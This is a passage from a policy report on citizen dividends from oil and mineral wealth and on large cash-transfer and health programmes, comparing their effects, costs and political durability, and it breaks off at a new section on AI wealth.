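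Brazil provides clearer evidence of cause and effect. Its paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, and many people who read poorly cast invalid votes. In 1998, electronic machines that showed candidates' photographs replaced paper in towns with more than 40,500 registered voters, while smaller towns kept paper for one more election. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara compared towns just above and below that limit. With the machines, roughly another tenth of all votes counted, mostly those of less educated people. States where more people voted by machine then spent more on health care, and fewer mothers with little schooling had underweight babies.

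Mass war sharply raised taxes on the rich. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that countries that mobilized mass armies raised taxes on the rich much more than others did. Extending the vote did not have the same effect on top tax rates. They argue that war made high taxes seem fair, because the rich could pay while poorer men fought. Modern armies need far fewer conscripts, so that argument is harder to use today.

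## Have dividends paid to every citizen from oil and mineral wealth lasted?

A citizen dividend is an equal payment to every citizen or resident from the income of a shared asset, such as an oil field. It avoids the need to identify the poor and gives middle-income voters a reason to support it. Few governments have tried it on a large scale. Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, but politicians have cut it heavily since 2016. Iran's payments lost most of their value to inflation, and Mongolia stopped paying after about two and a half years. The arrangements in Bolivia, which pays only older people, and Norway, which spends its oil income on public services instead, have been more stable.

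| Place | Source of the money | Who gets it | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Earnings of a fund built from oil royalties | Every resident | $1,000 a year in 1982, $1,200 in 2026 |
| Iran | Higher prices for fuel and bread | Nearly everyone | 455,000 rials a month from 2010 |
| Mongolia | Advance payments from mining companies, and loans | Every citizen | 21,000 tugriks ($17) a month in 2011 |
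| Bolivia | Gas taxes and profits of state companies | Everyone aged 60 or over | Up to 200 bolivianos ($27) a month in 2008 |
| Norway | Returns on a fund built from oil revenue | Nobody directly | None |

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights on its North Slope, and legislators soon spent the money. Much larger revenues were coming, and in 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals must go into it. The state can invest this money, known as the principal, but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again.

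The legislature decides what to do with the fund's earnings. In 1980 it voted to pay some of them to residents, with more for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down, so the first payment, in 1982, was an equal $1,000 for everyone. Children get the same as adults, and newcomers qualify after a full calendar year. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula in state law, which amounts to

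*D* = 0.5 × 0.21 × *E* / *N*

where *D* is the dividend, *E* is the fund's total net income over the past five years and *N* is the number of people who qualify. Since 21% of five years' income is about one average year's income, the formula shares out roughly half of what the fund earns in a year. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, 600,000 people would get $3,500 each.

The legislature followed the formula for more than 30 years. The dividend was so popular that in a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But oil revenue paid for most state services, Alaska had no personal income tax, and the price of oil collapsed in 2014. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the money for that year's dividend from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022.

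State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently set aside the fund's earnings for dividends, so that a governor could not veto the spending. The state constitution generally forbids committing revenue to a purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The court ruled that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not money coming out. The judges also found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had intended such a large change. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The dividend formula is still in state law, but the legislature can ignore it.

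Competition for the money became more direct in 2018, when the state began using the fund's earnings to pay for services as well as dividends. The law allows an annual draw of 5% of the fund's average value over five years. This draw provides more than 60% of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the fund. Larger dividends now leave less money for services such as schools and roads, unless the state raises taxes or draws more from the fund.

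In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed dividends of about $3,900, but the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The first dividend was also $1,000, when U.S. prices were less than a third of today's. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). In *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), Brad Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 each, or $1.8 billion more in total. He calls the cut a tax, and it is regressive because losing $2,700 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one.

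Meanwhile the fund had grown to $91.9 billion by 30 June 2026, about $125,000 per resident, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $74 billion of that was principal and the gains on it. The other $18 billion was in an earnings account that the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote.

The constitution protects the principal from spending, but not from inflation. The legislature can move some of the earnings into the principal each year to preserve its value, but in the year to June 2026 it did not make this transfer, which the corporation estimated at $1.5 billion. The 5% draw could also be too large. To sustain it, the fund must earn 5% a year plus inflation, and it fell short over the first five years of the new rule, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves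 after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. But the fund returned 12.4% in the latest year.

### What the dividend did for poverty and work

Official surveys miss much of the dividend because many people forget to report it and interviewers do not ask about the income of children under 15. In *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples*, Matthew Berman (2018) therefore recalculated family incomes with and without the full payment and compared both with the US poverty line.

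Among Alaska Natives in rural areas, where jobs are scarce, the dividend lowered the poverty rate from 26.7% to 14.3% in 2000. In 2011–2015, it lowered the rate only from 28.3% to 22.2%. The dividend had not kept up with inflation, and more families had so little other income that the payment could not lift them above the poverty line. It still helped many of the families that stayed poor, reducing the share of people living on less than half the poverty line from 13.4% to 8.1% in the later period.

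In *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, Berman (2024) estimates that Alaska's dividend has reduced the number of poor people statewide by 20% to 40% since 1990. It has barely changed inequality, lowering the Gini index by 0.02. Its effect on poverty is probably smaller now than in 2015, when the payment was $2,072.

These estimates assume that people would earn the same without the dividend. If it led them to work less, its effect on poverty would be smaller. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether it did. Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so they compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, that closely matched Alaska in the five years before the dividend began.

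From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic version, effectively no difference. The share working part time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, mostly among married women. Some of them may have cut their hours, and others may have taken a job for the first time.

Studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think it also created jobs, because people spent the money at local businesses. That is plausible, but their estimate of the effect on employment ranges from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a collapse in work but not the fall that the lottery studies predict. The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on, and a much larger payment could have a different effect.

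### Iran's payments and inflation

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. The government had long sold fuel far below its market value, which helped rich families most because they used more of it. In December 2010 it raised energy and bread prices to two to nine times their previous level. In return, it paid households 455,000 rials a month for each member, giving Iranians in cash part of the oil wealth they had been receiving as cheap petrol.

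About 70 million people received the payment in 2011, according to the IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*. It was worth $90 a month at purchasing power parity, or about $3 a day. Minus what families now paid for energy, it equaled 44.3% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3.2% for the richest fifth. It must have reduced poverty considerably at first.

*Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) found little evidence that the payments made poor people in Iran stop working, although many Iranians believed they did. About 30% of households registered too late for the first three months of payments, so the study compared them with households that were paid from the start. It also compared households by how large a share of their income the payment made up.

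Neither comparison showed a general fall in work, although young people with weak ties to the job market may have worked less. Women and self-employed men worked more, perhaps because the money paid for childcare or helped them expand a business. The second comparison is more informative because three months is a short time to give up a job. The results matter because the payment was large enough that poor families could have cut their hours substantially.

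The government did not raise the payment as prices rose. The scheme cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap, which added to inflation. Tighter US sanctions in 2012 then badly damaged the economy. President Hassan Rouhani tried to end the payments in his budget for 2018, but parliament overruled him, and his plan may have contributed to protests that winter. The payments continued, but inflation eroded most of their value. At the exchange rate that Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, 455,000 rials were worth about 30 US cents.

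Later governments added new payments, which have lost value in the same way. In January 2026, during another wave of protests, the government announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials per person for certain goods, to make up for ending a cheap exchange rate for importers. The credit was worth about $7, according to Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*, and $6.25 by early February, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026). Food prices that month were about twice as high as a year earlier.

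### Mongolia's promises

Mongolia began paying dividends before it had the income to support them. In the 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugriks from mining, and the other promised 1.5 million, or about $1,300. The country's largest copper and gold mine, Oyu Tolgoi, did not start exporting until 2013.

Parliament created a Human Development Fund in 2009 to keep the promise. It paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks in 2010, then 21,000 a month. The fund saved almost nothing. Much of its money came from mining companies' advance payments and from loans, both of which used up future revenue.

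The share of Mongolians below the national poverty line fell from about 39% in 2010 to 27% in 2012. The economy also grew by 17% in 2011, so the payments account for only part of the fall. Ying Yeung and Stephen Howes conclude in *Resources-to-Cash* (2015) that the payments reduced poverty and inequality, but that the country could not afford them. There is little evidence about their effect on work. The universal payments ended in mid-2012, and the government that took office after that year's election went back to an earlier scheme that paid only for children.

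### Bolivia's pension

Bolivia limits its payment to older people, which makes it much cheaper than paying every citizen. Since 2008 everyone aged 60 or over has been entitled to the Renta Dignidad, whether or not they ever had a formal job. It began at 200 bolivianos a month, or 150 for people with another pension. By 2019 the payment for people without another pension had risen to 350. The money comes from a tax on oil and gas and from the profits of state-owned companies.

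The International Labour Organization reports that the pension reduced poverty in recipients' households by about 14%. The pension is weaker evidence about how payments affect work than the payments in Alaska or Iran, because many recipients would be retiring anyway.

To fund the pension, Bolivian President Evo Morales took part of the gas tax away from regional governments, which protested strongly. The pension survived that dispute and several changes of president. An earlier version, the Bonosol, did not last as long. It was introduced just before the 1997 election and paid older people about $248 a year, but the next government suspended it and later paid a much smaller sum. Bolivia's gas production has roughly halved since 2014, so the pension increasingly needs money from elsewhere.

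### Norway's alternative

Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests abroad, which limits Dutch disease. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule that they should spend only the fund's expected long-term return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The money they spend goes through the national budget, where it pays for more than a fifth of spending on health care, education, pensions and other services.

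Norway uses its oil wealth to fund public services that would otherwise require higher taxes, rather than sending citizens a cheque. The country has almost no extreme poverty and high employment, but it already had a strong economy and a growing welfare state before it found oil.

Norway's constitution does not protect the fund. Parliament could spend much more of it by an ordinary vote, and it did exceed the 3% spending rule during the pandemic in 2020. The main parties have kept to the rule over the long run because they broadly agree on it, voters support it, and the government publishes how much it withdraws. This arrangement would be hard to copy in a country where each party expects its rivals to spend whatever it saves.

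### The case for "oil to cash"

Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development proposed in *Oil to Cash* (2011) that governments of poor countries pay some or all of their oil revenue directly to citizens. He developed the idea with Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz in a 2015 book of the same name. The payments would be equal, regular and public. The government would tax the payments like any other income, so it would still have money for services but would have to ask citizens for it.

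Suppose a country of 10 million people earns $500 million a year from oil. If the money goes to ministries and officials steal a tenth of it, few people will notice. But if the government pays it to citizens, and each expects $50 and gets $45, they will all know something is wrong. And if the government takes $15 of the $50 in tax, people have a reason to ask what they are getting for it. The contrast between teachers' pay and school grants in Uganda fits this argument.

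Some experimental evidence supports the part about tax. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) reports that people in an Indonesian district were more willing to monitor the local budget when they were led to think of it as their taxes rather than as a windfall. Alaska supports the idea that dividends make people care about the source of the money. Berman argues that the dividend built political support for managing the fund cautiously. But Alaskans could not prevent the cuts, even though they can vote out their governor. Citizens of an autocracy might know exactly how much money was missing and be unable to do anything about it.

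Berman cites a 2011 estimate by the economist Paul Segal that paying out resource income as equal cash transfers could cut global extreme poverty by between a quarter and two-thirds. Brookings, an American research organisation, has published a similar argument for bringing Alaska's model to African producers. But Berman says attempts to pay out even part of this income are rare, and oil-rich countries usually share it through cheap fuel instead.

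The main obstacle to direct payments is that the people who would have to approve them, such as rulers who buy support with oil money, would lose from them. Direct payments would help most in countries where officials steal the most, but those countries are the least likely to adopt them. A country that has only just found oil may have a better chance because few people depend on the money yet, but Mongolia's politicians used that moment to compete over who could promise voters more.

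Honest governments have reasons to hesitate to pay dividends too. Oil income is often small per person in a populous country. Nigeria's $350 billion in oil income over 35 years came to a little over $100 per person per year. That would have helped poor families a good deal, but paying out all of it would have left the state without most of its revenue until it learned to collect taxes. Where a country lacks roads and clinics, its government may reasonably want to build them first, if it can be trusted to do so.

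### Why funds last longer than payments

Politicians cannot spend the principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund without a constitutional amendment, which requires two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, so the principal is safe if nobody acts. The dividend is less secure because the legislature must approve it every year and the governor can veto it. The expanded US Child Tax Credit similarly ended because Congress did not vote to extend it.

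The principal and the dividend also face different pressure. Legislators can leave the principal alone without losing money from their budget, but paying a full dividend takes money they could use to avoid raising taxes or closing schools. Cutting the dividend takes a moderate amount from each of many recipients, while teachers, contractors and others who depend on the state budget have more at stake and are better organised.

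Iran had no fund to protect, but its payments survived because politicians feared protests. They maintained the number of rials paid, because people notice when a payment stops, but rising prices reduced what those rials could buy. Linking the payment to prices would have prevented this, but only if the government had enough revenue to fund the increases without printing money. Mongolia had neither savings nor steady income, so no legal guarantee could have kept its payments going for long. In Bolivia, a specific tax and a large group of older voters who relied on the pension helped protect it.

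A constitution could protect a dividend as well as the fund that pays it. In 2021 Governor Dunleavy proposed an amendment to guarantee Alaska's dividend, but the legislature did not pass it. A guarantee would make the dividend much harder to cut, but it would also force the state to keep paying everyone, including its richest residents, even in a year when it could not afford to run its schools.

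## Which anti-poverty programmes have reached tens of millions of people?

Several governments have paid cash to tens of millions of poor people for many years, mostly from ordinary taxes rather than an oil fund. Foreign donors have supplied HIV drugs and childhood vaccines on a similar scale.

To judge whether such a programme worked at scale, it helps to know how many people it reached, what effect researchers measured, what it cost, how many years it lasted and how many changes of government it survived. To measure the effect, researchers should compare people or places in the programme with similar ones outside it, because poverty can fall for other reasons.

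### Brazil's Bolsa Família

Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created Bolsa Família ("family grant") in 2003 by merging several smaller schemes, some of which his predecessor and rival had started. It sends poor families a monthly payment, usually to the mother, provided their children attend school and get vaccinations and health checks. After ten years it reached 50 million people, about a quarter of the population, according to Campello and Neri, who edited a book on its first decade while Campello was the minister in charge.

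Brazil's Bolsa Família paid 19.1 million families R$15 billion in November 2026, according to Crítica's *Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro* (2026). A year at that rate would cost about 1.4% of Brazil's output. The average payment was R$783.63, as O Dia's *Beneficiários com NIS de final 3 a 0 recebem Bolsa Família* (2026) reports. For a family of three, that is R$261 per person, a little below Brazil's 2025 extreme poverty line of R$279 a month.

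For most of its history the programme was much cheaper. In 2019 it cost about R$33 billion (IHU, 2019), less than 1% of the federal budget and under 0.5% of output. Souza, Osorio and colleagues estimated in *Os efeitos do Programa Bolsa Família sobre a pobreza e a desigualdade* (2019) that the payments reduced poverty by 15% and extreme poverty by 25%, and accounted for about a tenth of the fall in Brazilian inequality between 2001 and 2015. That is a large effect for so little money, but other changes, such as rising wages and pensions, accounted for most of the fall in inequality.

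According to newer figures from Brazil's statistics agency, reported in NovoEste's *IBGE* (2026), extreme poverty was 4.6% in 2025 and would have been 11% without social programmes. The difference is about 13.5 million people. The calculation covers all social programmes, not only Bolsa Família, and subtracts the benefits from people's incomes as if nobody would have worked more without them. On the other hand, household surveys miss some benefits, which makes the effect look smaller.

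A larger group of Brazilians live on less than $8.30 a day, the World Bank's higher poverty line. Their share of the population fell from 26.5% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025, mainly because of a strong job market (Lira, 2026, *Emprego aquecido tirou 3,4 milhões de brasileiros da pobreza em 2025*). Extreme poverty barely changed that year, and income inequality rose (Nery, 2026, *Brasil tira 3,4 milhões de pessoas da pobreza*). Jobs helped people near the higher line more than the very poorest, who depend more on the payments.

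The programme has also survived presidents who disliked it. Jair Bolsonaro, who had attacked it for years as a congressman, renamed it Auxílio Brasil in 2021 and raised the minimum payment to R$600 shortly before the 2022 election, which he lost to Lula. Lula restored the name Bolsa Família in 2023 and kept the R$600 minimum. The next increase took effect in October 2026, the month of another presidential election. *Bolsa Família chega a R$ 1.339 em novembro; veja quem recebe* (Malagolini, 2026) gives the increase as 15.04%.

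Competition for votes made the programme more generous, but not always better designed. Bolsonaro's minimum payment was the same for a person living alone as for a family of five, which led many families to register as several one-person households. Lula's government added supplements for children and tightened the checks.

Another rule deals with the fear that people will turn down jobs to keep the money. A family whose income rises above the limit can keep half its payment for a year, as long as its income per member is no more than half the minimum wage. Until June 2025, new entrants could keep the half payment for two years.

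### South Africa and Indonesia

South Africa introduced its Child Support Grant in 1998, at R100 a month for poor children under seven. The government later extended it to poor children under 18, and about 13 million children now benefit. In 2025 the grant was R560 a month (about $31) per child, and single parents could claim it if they earned less than R5,600 a month. At that rate, paying it for 13 million children costs about R87 billion a year, or 1.2% of output. The grant is a legal right and has no strict conditions. Brazil's Bolsa Família, by contrast, can enrol only as many families as its budget allows, and in early 2020 more than a million eligible families were on a waiting list.

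Jorge Agüero, Michael Carter and Ingrid Woolard (2007) found that South African children who received the grant for most of their first three years grew taller than similar children who received it for less time. Height at that age is a good sign of nutrition. The study was not randomised, and parents who applied early may have differed in other ways, although the researchers tried to adjust for how eager parents were to apply. The grant reduces hunger in a country where about a third of the workforce has no job, but it is too small to end poverty. It pays well below the roughly R800 a month that the national statistics office says one person needs for food alone.

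The African National Congress had a majority in parliament from the grant's creation until 2024, when it needed a coalition to stay in power. The coalition kept the grant, but no government led by another party has yet had the chance to cut it.

Indonesia's Family Hope Programme, known as PKH, began in 2007 with about half a million families and now pays about 10 million, or some 40 million people. Mothers receive the money if they use health services and send their children to school. The 2025 budget was about Rp29 trillion, or 0.1% of national output.

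The government chose at random which of 360 subdistricts would get PKH first, and most of the others still did not have it six years later. Nur Cahyadi, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and colleagues (2020) could therefore compare about 14,000 households over a much longer period than most trials allow. The programme halved the share of children aged 7 to 15 who were out of school and reduced stunting by nearly a quarter. Families did not become noticeably richer, so the case for PKH depends on how it may benefit the children when they grow up. Its founder left office in 2014, and two presidents from other parties have kept it since.

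### Cash in Kenyan villages

The most detailed evidence on how cash affects a local economy comes from Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each between 2014 and 2017, or about 75% of such a household's annual spending. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the effects in 653 villages. A lottery decided which villages got the money, and another decided whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in an area would get it. Comparing these areas let the researchers measure the effects on people who lived near recipients but received nothing.

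At the programme's peak, the payments added more than 15% to the annual output of the villages that received them. About 18 months after the money started to arrive, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, about the same gain as recipients. Most of this increase came from higher wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

The explanation is that one person's spending is another's income. Suppose that people spend a share *m* of each extra dollar on things that other villagers make or sell. Those villagers then spend a share *m* of what they earn, and so on. In total, each dollar from outside adds

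*m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = *m* / (1 − *m*)

to local output. Egger and colleagues put *m* at about 0.76, which gives $3.20 for each dollar. When they added up the changes they observed in spending and income, they got about $2.50. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than five.

Local businesses could sell more without raising prices because they had time to spare. The average shop or workshop had fewer than two customers an hour, and a mill owner can grind more grain in the time otherwise spent waiting. But among people who received nothing, households that had been too well off to qualify gained the most, so inequality hardly fell.

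The recipients may have benefited for years. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that they were still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. These results are unpublished, and the charity has an interest in them. GiveDirectly also describes a programme in Uganda where the gains from cash grants had largely disappeared after nine years, but reappeared among men during the pandemic, when recipients coped better than others.

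A second trial tested whether it matters how long payments last. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023), which two GiveDirectly directors co-wrote, studied 295 villages. In 44 of them, every adult was promised about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same daily amount for two years, and those in 71 got about $500 at once. The other 100 villages got nothing.

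After about two years, adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. In villages with the 12-year promise, the number of businesses outside farming had risen by 25% and their income after costs had nearly doubled. The lump sum did at least as well, but small payments lasting only two years had less effect. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because starting a business takes a sum that poor people find hard to save. A lump sum covers it immediately, and people who expect ten more years of income have more reason to save for it. Many of them joined savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the pooled money. If they are right, a credible promise of future income can change how people use money they already have.

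None of the payments reduced the total amount of work. People did less paid farm work for others and more work in their own businesses. The price estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise.

### Cash and infant deaths

For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Walker, Shankar and colleagues returned to the 653 villages and collected records of more than 100,000 births. Among recipient households with a pregnancy during the programme, deaths before age one fell by 48%, or about 19 per 1,000 births. Deaths before age five fell by 45%.

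The effect disappeared quickly when the money arrived more than three months before or after a birth. Around the time of birth, women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week, a fall of more than half, and 45% more births took place in hospitals. They also had better nutrition and fewer serious health problems. Births rose temporarily, but this cannot explain the result, because the effect was largest among women who were already pregnant when they learned about the money.

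The figures rely on families' memories, though parents rarely forget the birth or death of a child. A trial in Rwanda also found fewer child deaths in recipient households, 2 compared with 13 in the comparison group, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. The Kenyan study needs repeating elsewhere, especially where fewer babies die to begin with.

### Would a national programme have the same effects?

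Egger and colleagues warn that their results from Kenya may not carry over to a national programme. The payments they studied were worth less than 0.1% of the country's output and came from foreign donors. A national programme funded by taxes would take spending power from some people and give it to others, so the economy would grow less for each dollar paid out. If the government printed the money, prices would probably rise. If foreign donors paid, the local currency could strengthen and hurt exporters, an effect known as Dutch disease. Cities may also have fewer idle shops and mills to meet extra demand.

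Cash programmes can raise prices where local supply cannot keep up. In the Philippines, a government programme raised the prices of protein-rich foods such as eggs and fish by 5% to 7% in some villages. Deon Filmer and colleagues found that stunting then increased among young children whose families did not qualify for the money. The harm was greatest in remote villages where most households received payments.

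Evidence from national programmes is more encouraging overall. François Gerard, Joana Naritomi and Joana Silva (2021) found that when Bolsa Família expanded in 2009, formal employment grew more in the Brazilian municipalities that gained more recipients. This is consistent with the payments increasing demand for local workers, but the comparison does not show how much of the growth came at the expense of municipalities that gained fewer recipients.

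### Weaker results in the United States

Cash has had smaller benefits in recent American trials. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year, and the share working or looking for work fell by 4.1 percentage points. They felt better in the first year, but not after that. A related paper, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found that their physical health did not improve.

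The money still made recipients better off, since they lost only $1,800 of other income for each $12,000 they received. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that recipients' households spent at least $300 more a month, mostly on basics such as housing and food.

In *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) gave poor mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after their child's birth. At age four, the two groups of children did not differ significantly in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity. The New Republic's *Cash Payments Were Never Meant to Be a Cure-All for Poor Americans* suggests that pandemic aid, which both groups received, may have hidden some of the effect.

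Reviews of American cash pilots differ on how the payments affect work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports more full-time work in most of the programmes for which it gives figures. However, the group campaigns for cash payments, and its review includes studies without random assignment. Many of these pilots took place as the economy recovered from the pandemic, when more people were finding work anyway. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, found that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomised trials but fell by 3.2 points in the four largest. The larger trials deserve more weight, although even they provide little evidence about a permanent national programme.

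These results are compatible with the Kenyan ones. Many Kenyan recipients lacked the money to buy stock for a shop or pay for a hospital birth, while poor Americans have more access to credit, food aid and emergency care. The American trials also paid people scattered across large economies, so they could not test whether the spending created work for neighbours.

### HIV drugs and vaccines

In 2000 a year of HIV treatment cost $10,000 or more per patient, and very few Africans received it. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered to sell a combination of three drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Indian law did not then allow patents on medicines themselves, so Cipla could legally make copies. Competition between generic manufacturers, larger orders and better drugs have since cut the yearly price to about $37.

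Much of the original price was therefore rent from patents. Patents also give companies a reason to develop new drugs, but companies earned nearly all their HIV income in rich countries, so cheap sales in Africa cost them little. Several companies later allowed generic manufacturers to supply poor countries through the UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool.

President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV abroad, in 2003. At first it bought mostly brand-name drugs. In 2004 US regulators created a way to approve generic versions for use abroad, and generics rose from 15% of the drugs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008, according to Charles Holmes and colleagues (2010). In 2024 the programme supported treatment for about 20 million people.

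Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with 18 others. Between 2004 and 2008, the odds of an adult dying were 16% lower in the nine than if those countries had followed the same trend as the others. The Bush administration did not pick the countries at random, but other evidence supports the result. Jacob Bor and colleagues (2013) found that adult life expectancy in part of rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, rose from 49 years in 2003 to 60 in 2011 as HIV treatment became available.

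Low prices were not enough where a government did not want to provide the drugs. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimate that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

Gavi, a partnership of governments, UN agencies, companies and the Gates Foundation, has helped vaccinate more than a billion children in poorer countries since 2000. It combines these countries' orders so that manufacturers can plan for large, steady sales. More companies entered the market, and the price of a vaccine against five diseases fell from about $3.60 a dose in 2007 to under $1. For a vaccine against pneumonia, donors signed binding contracts in advance to pay extra for the first doses, because manufacturers would not build factories based on a promise that politicians could later break.

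Countries pay a growing share of the cost of Gavi-supported vaccines as they become richer. Patrick Jaupart, Lizzie Dipple and Stefan Dercon (2019) estimate that Gavi's support raised the share of infants who received the basic three-dose vaccine by about 12 percentage points and reduced child deaths. The effect on deaths is less certain because other health care was improving at the same time.

### When a good is better than cash

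Cash lets people buy what they need most, and it is usually cheaper to deliver than goods. In Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) found that distributing $40 worth of food cost about $11, while distributing $40 in cash cost about $3. However, the food raised calorie intake more than the cash did. For ordinary goods that local shops can supply, cash is generally better unless the aim is to increase consumption of a particular good.

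HIV drugs are different because a large buyer can get a lower price than any patient could alone. A $1,000 payment would have bought about five weeks of treatment at the 2000 price, and would buy 27 years of drugs at today's price, although clinics and tests cost extra. Only some people need treatment, so giving everyone the same amount of cash would leave patients with too little and others with money meant for drugs.

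Vaccines also protect people who do not take them. Suppose a dose costs $2, and a parent would pay $1.50 for the protection it gives their child, while the neighbours gain $3 worth of protection. Even a parent who could afford the dose would not buy it, although it is worth $4.50 to the village. Free vaccination solves this problem because the parent no longer has to pay.

People may also buy too little of something that mainly benefits themselves and their families. In Kenya, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas (2010) found that raising the price of a mosquito net for pregnant women from zero to $0.60 cut the share who took one by 60 percentage points. Many of the women were poor, but giving them a small amount of cash would probably not have had the same effect as giving them a free net.

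Cash can also save lives, but it usually costs more per life saved. In the Kenyan study, giving $1,000 to each of 1,000 households with a birth would prevent about 19 infant deaths, at around $53,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for about a tenth of that. Walker and colleagues argue that cash given in the last three months of pregnancy would be about as cost-effective as several health measures that the World Health Organization recommends. Unlike a net or a vaccine, the $1,000 also gives a poor family more to live on.

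### The programmes compared

| Programme | People reached | Measured effect | Yearly cost | Started | Changes of governing party survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família | About 50 million | Extreme poverty down 25% (2019 study) | 1.4% of Brazil's output | 2003 | Three |
| Child Support Grant | 13 million children | Better early growth | 1.2% of South Africa's output | 1998 | None, but kept by a coalition |
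| PKH | About 40 million | Stunting down nearly a quarter | 0.1% of Indonesia's output | 2007 | Two |
| PEPFAR | About 20 million on treatment | Odds of adult death down 16% | About $5 billion | 2003 | Three, then cuts in 2025 |
| Gavi | Over 1 billion children since 2000 | Vaccine coverage up 12 points | About $2 billion | 2000 | Many, in donor countries |

Brazil's Bolsa Família has the best record on reach and political survival, and Indonesia's PKH has the best evidence of results at low cost. South Africa's Child Support Grant has not yet proved that it can survive politically. PEPFAR probably saved the most lives for its size, but its patients cannot vote in the United States, which pays for it.

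All five programmes give people something simple and standard, such as a fixed payment, a pill or a vaccine. This makes it easy to train staff and notice when something does not arrive. They also grew over many years, which gave governments time to build the lists and payment systems they needed. The cash programmes spread their money across the whole country, so politicians from rival parties had reasons to keep them and claim the credit.

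Good evidence helped some of these programmes to grow, but it does not guarantee that a programme will last. Mexico's Prospera, which began in 1997 as Progresa, was one of the first large cash programmes to be tested in a randomised trial, and governments around the world copied it. It improved schooling and health, reached more than six million families and survived two changes of governing party. But in 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced it with his own scholarships and other payments.

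## Would AI wealth reach poor people differently from oil wealth?

Most of the money from an oil field goes first to the government of the country where the oil is, and many of those countries are poor. Most AI money goes first to companies in the United States and China, though it could still reach poor people elsewhere through wages, cheaper goods, ownership or transfers.

### Would poor countries still have something to sell?

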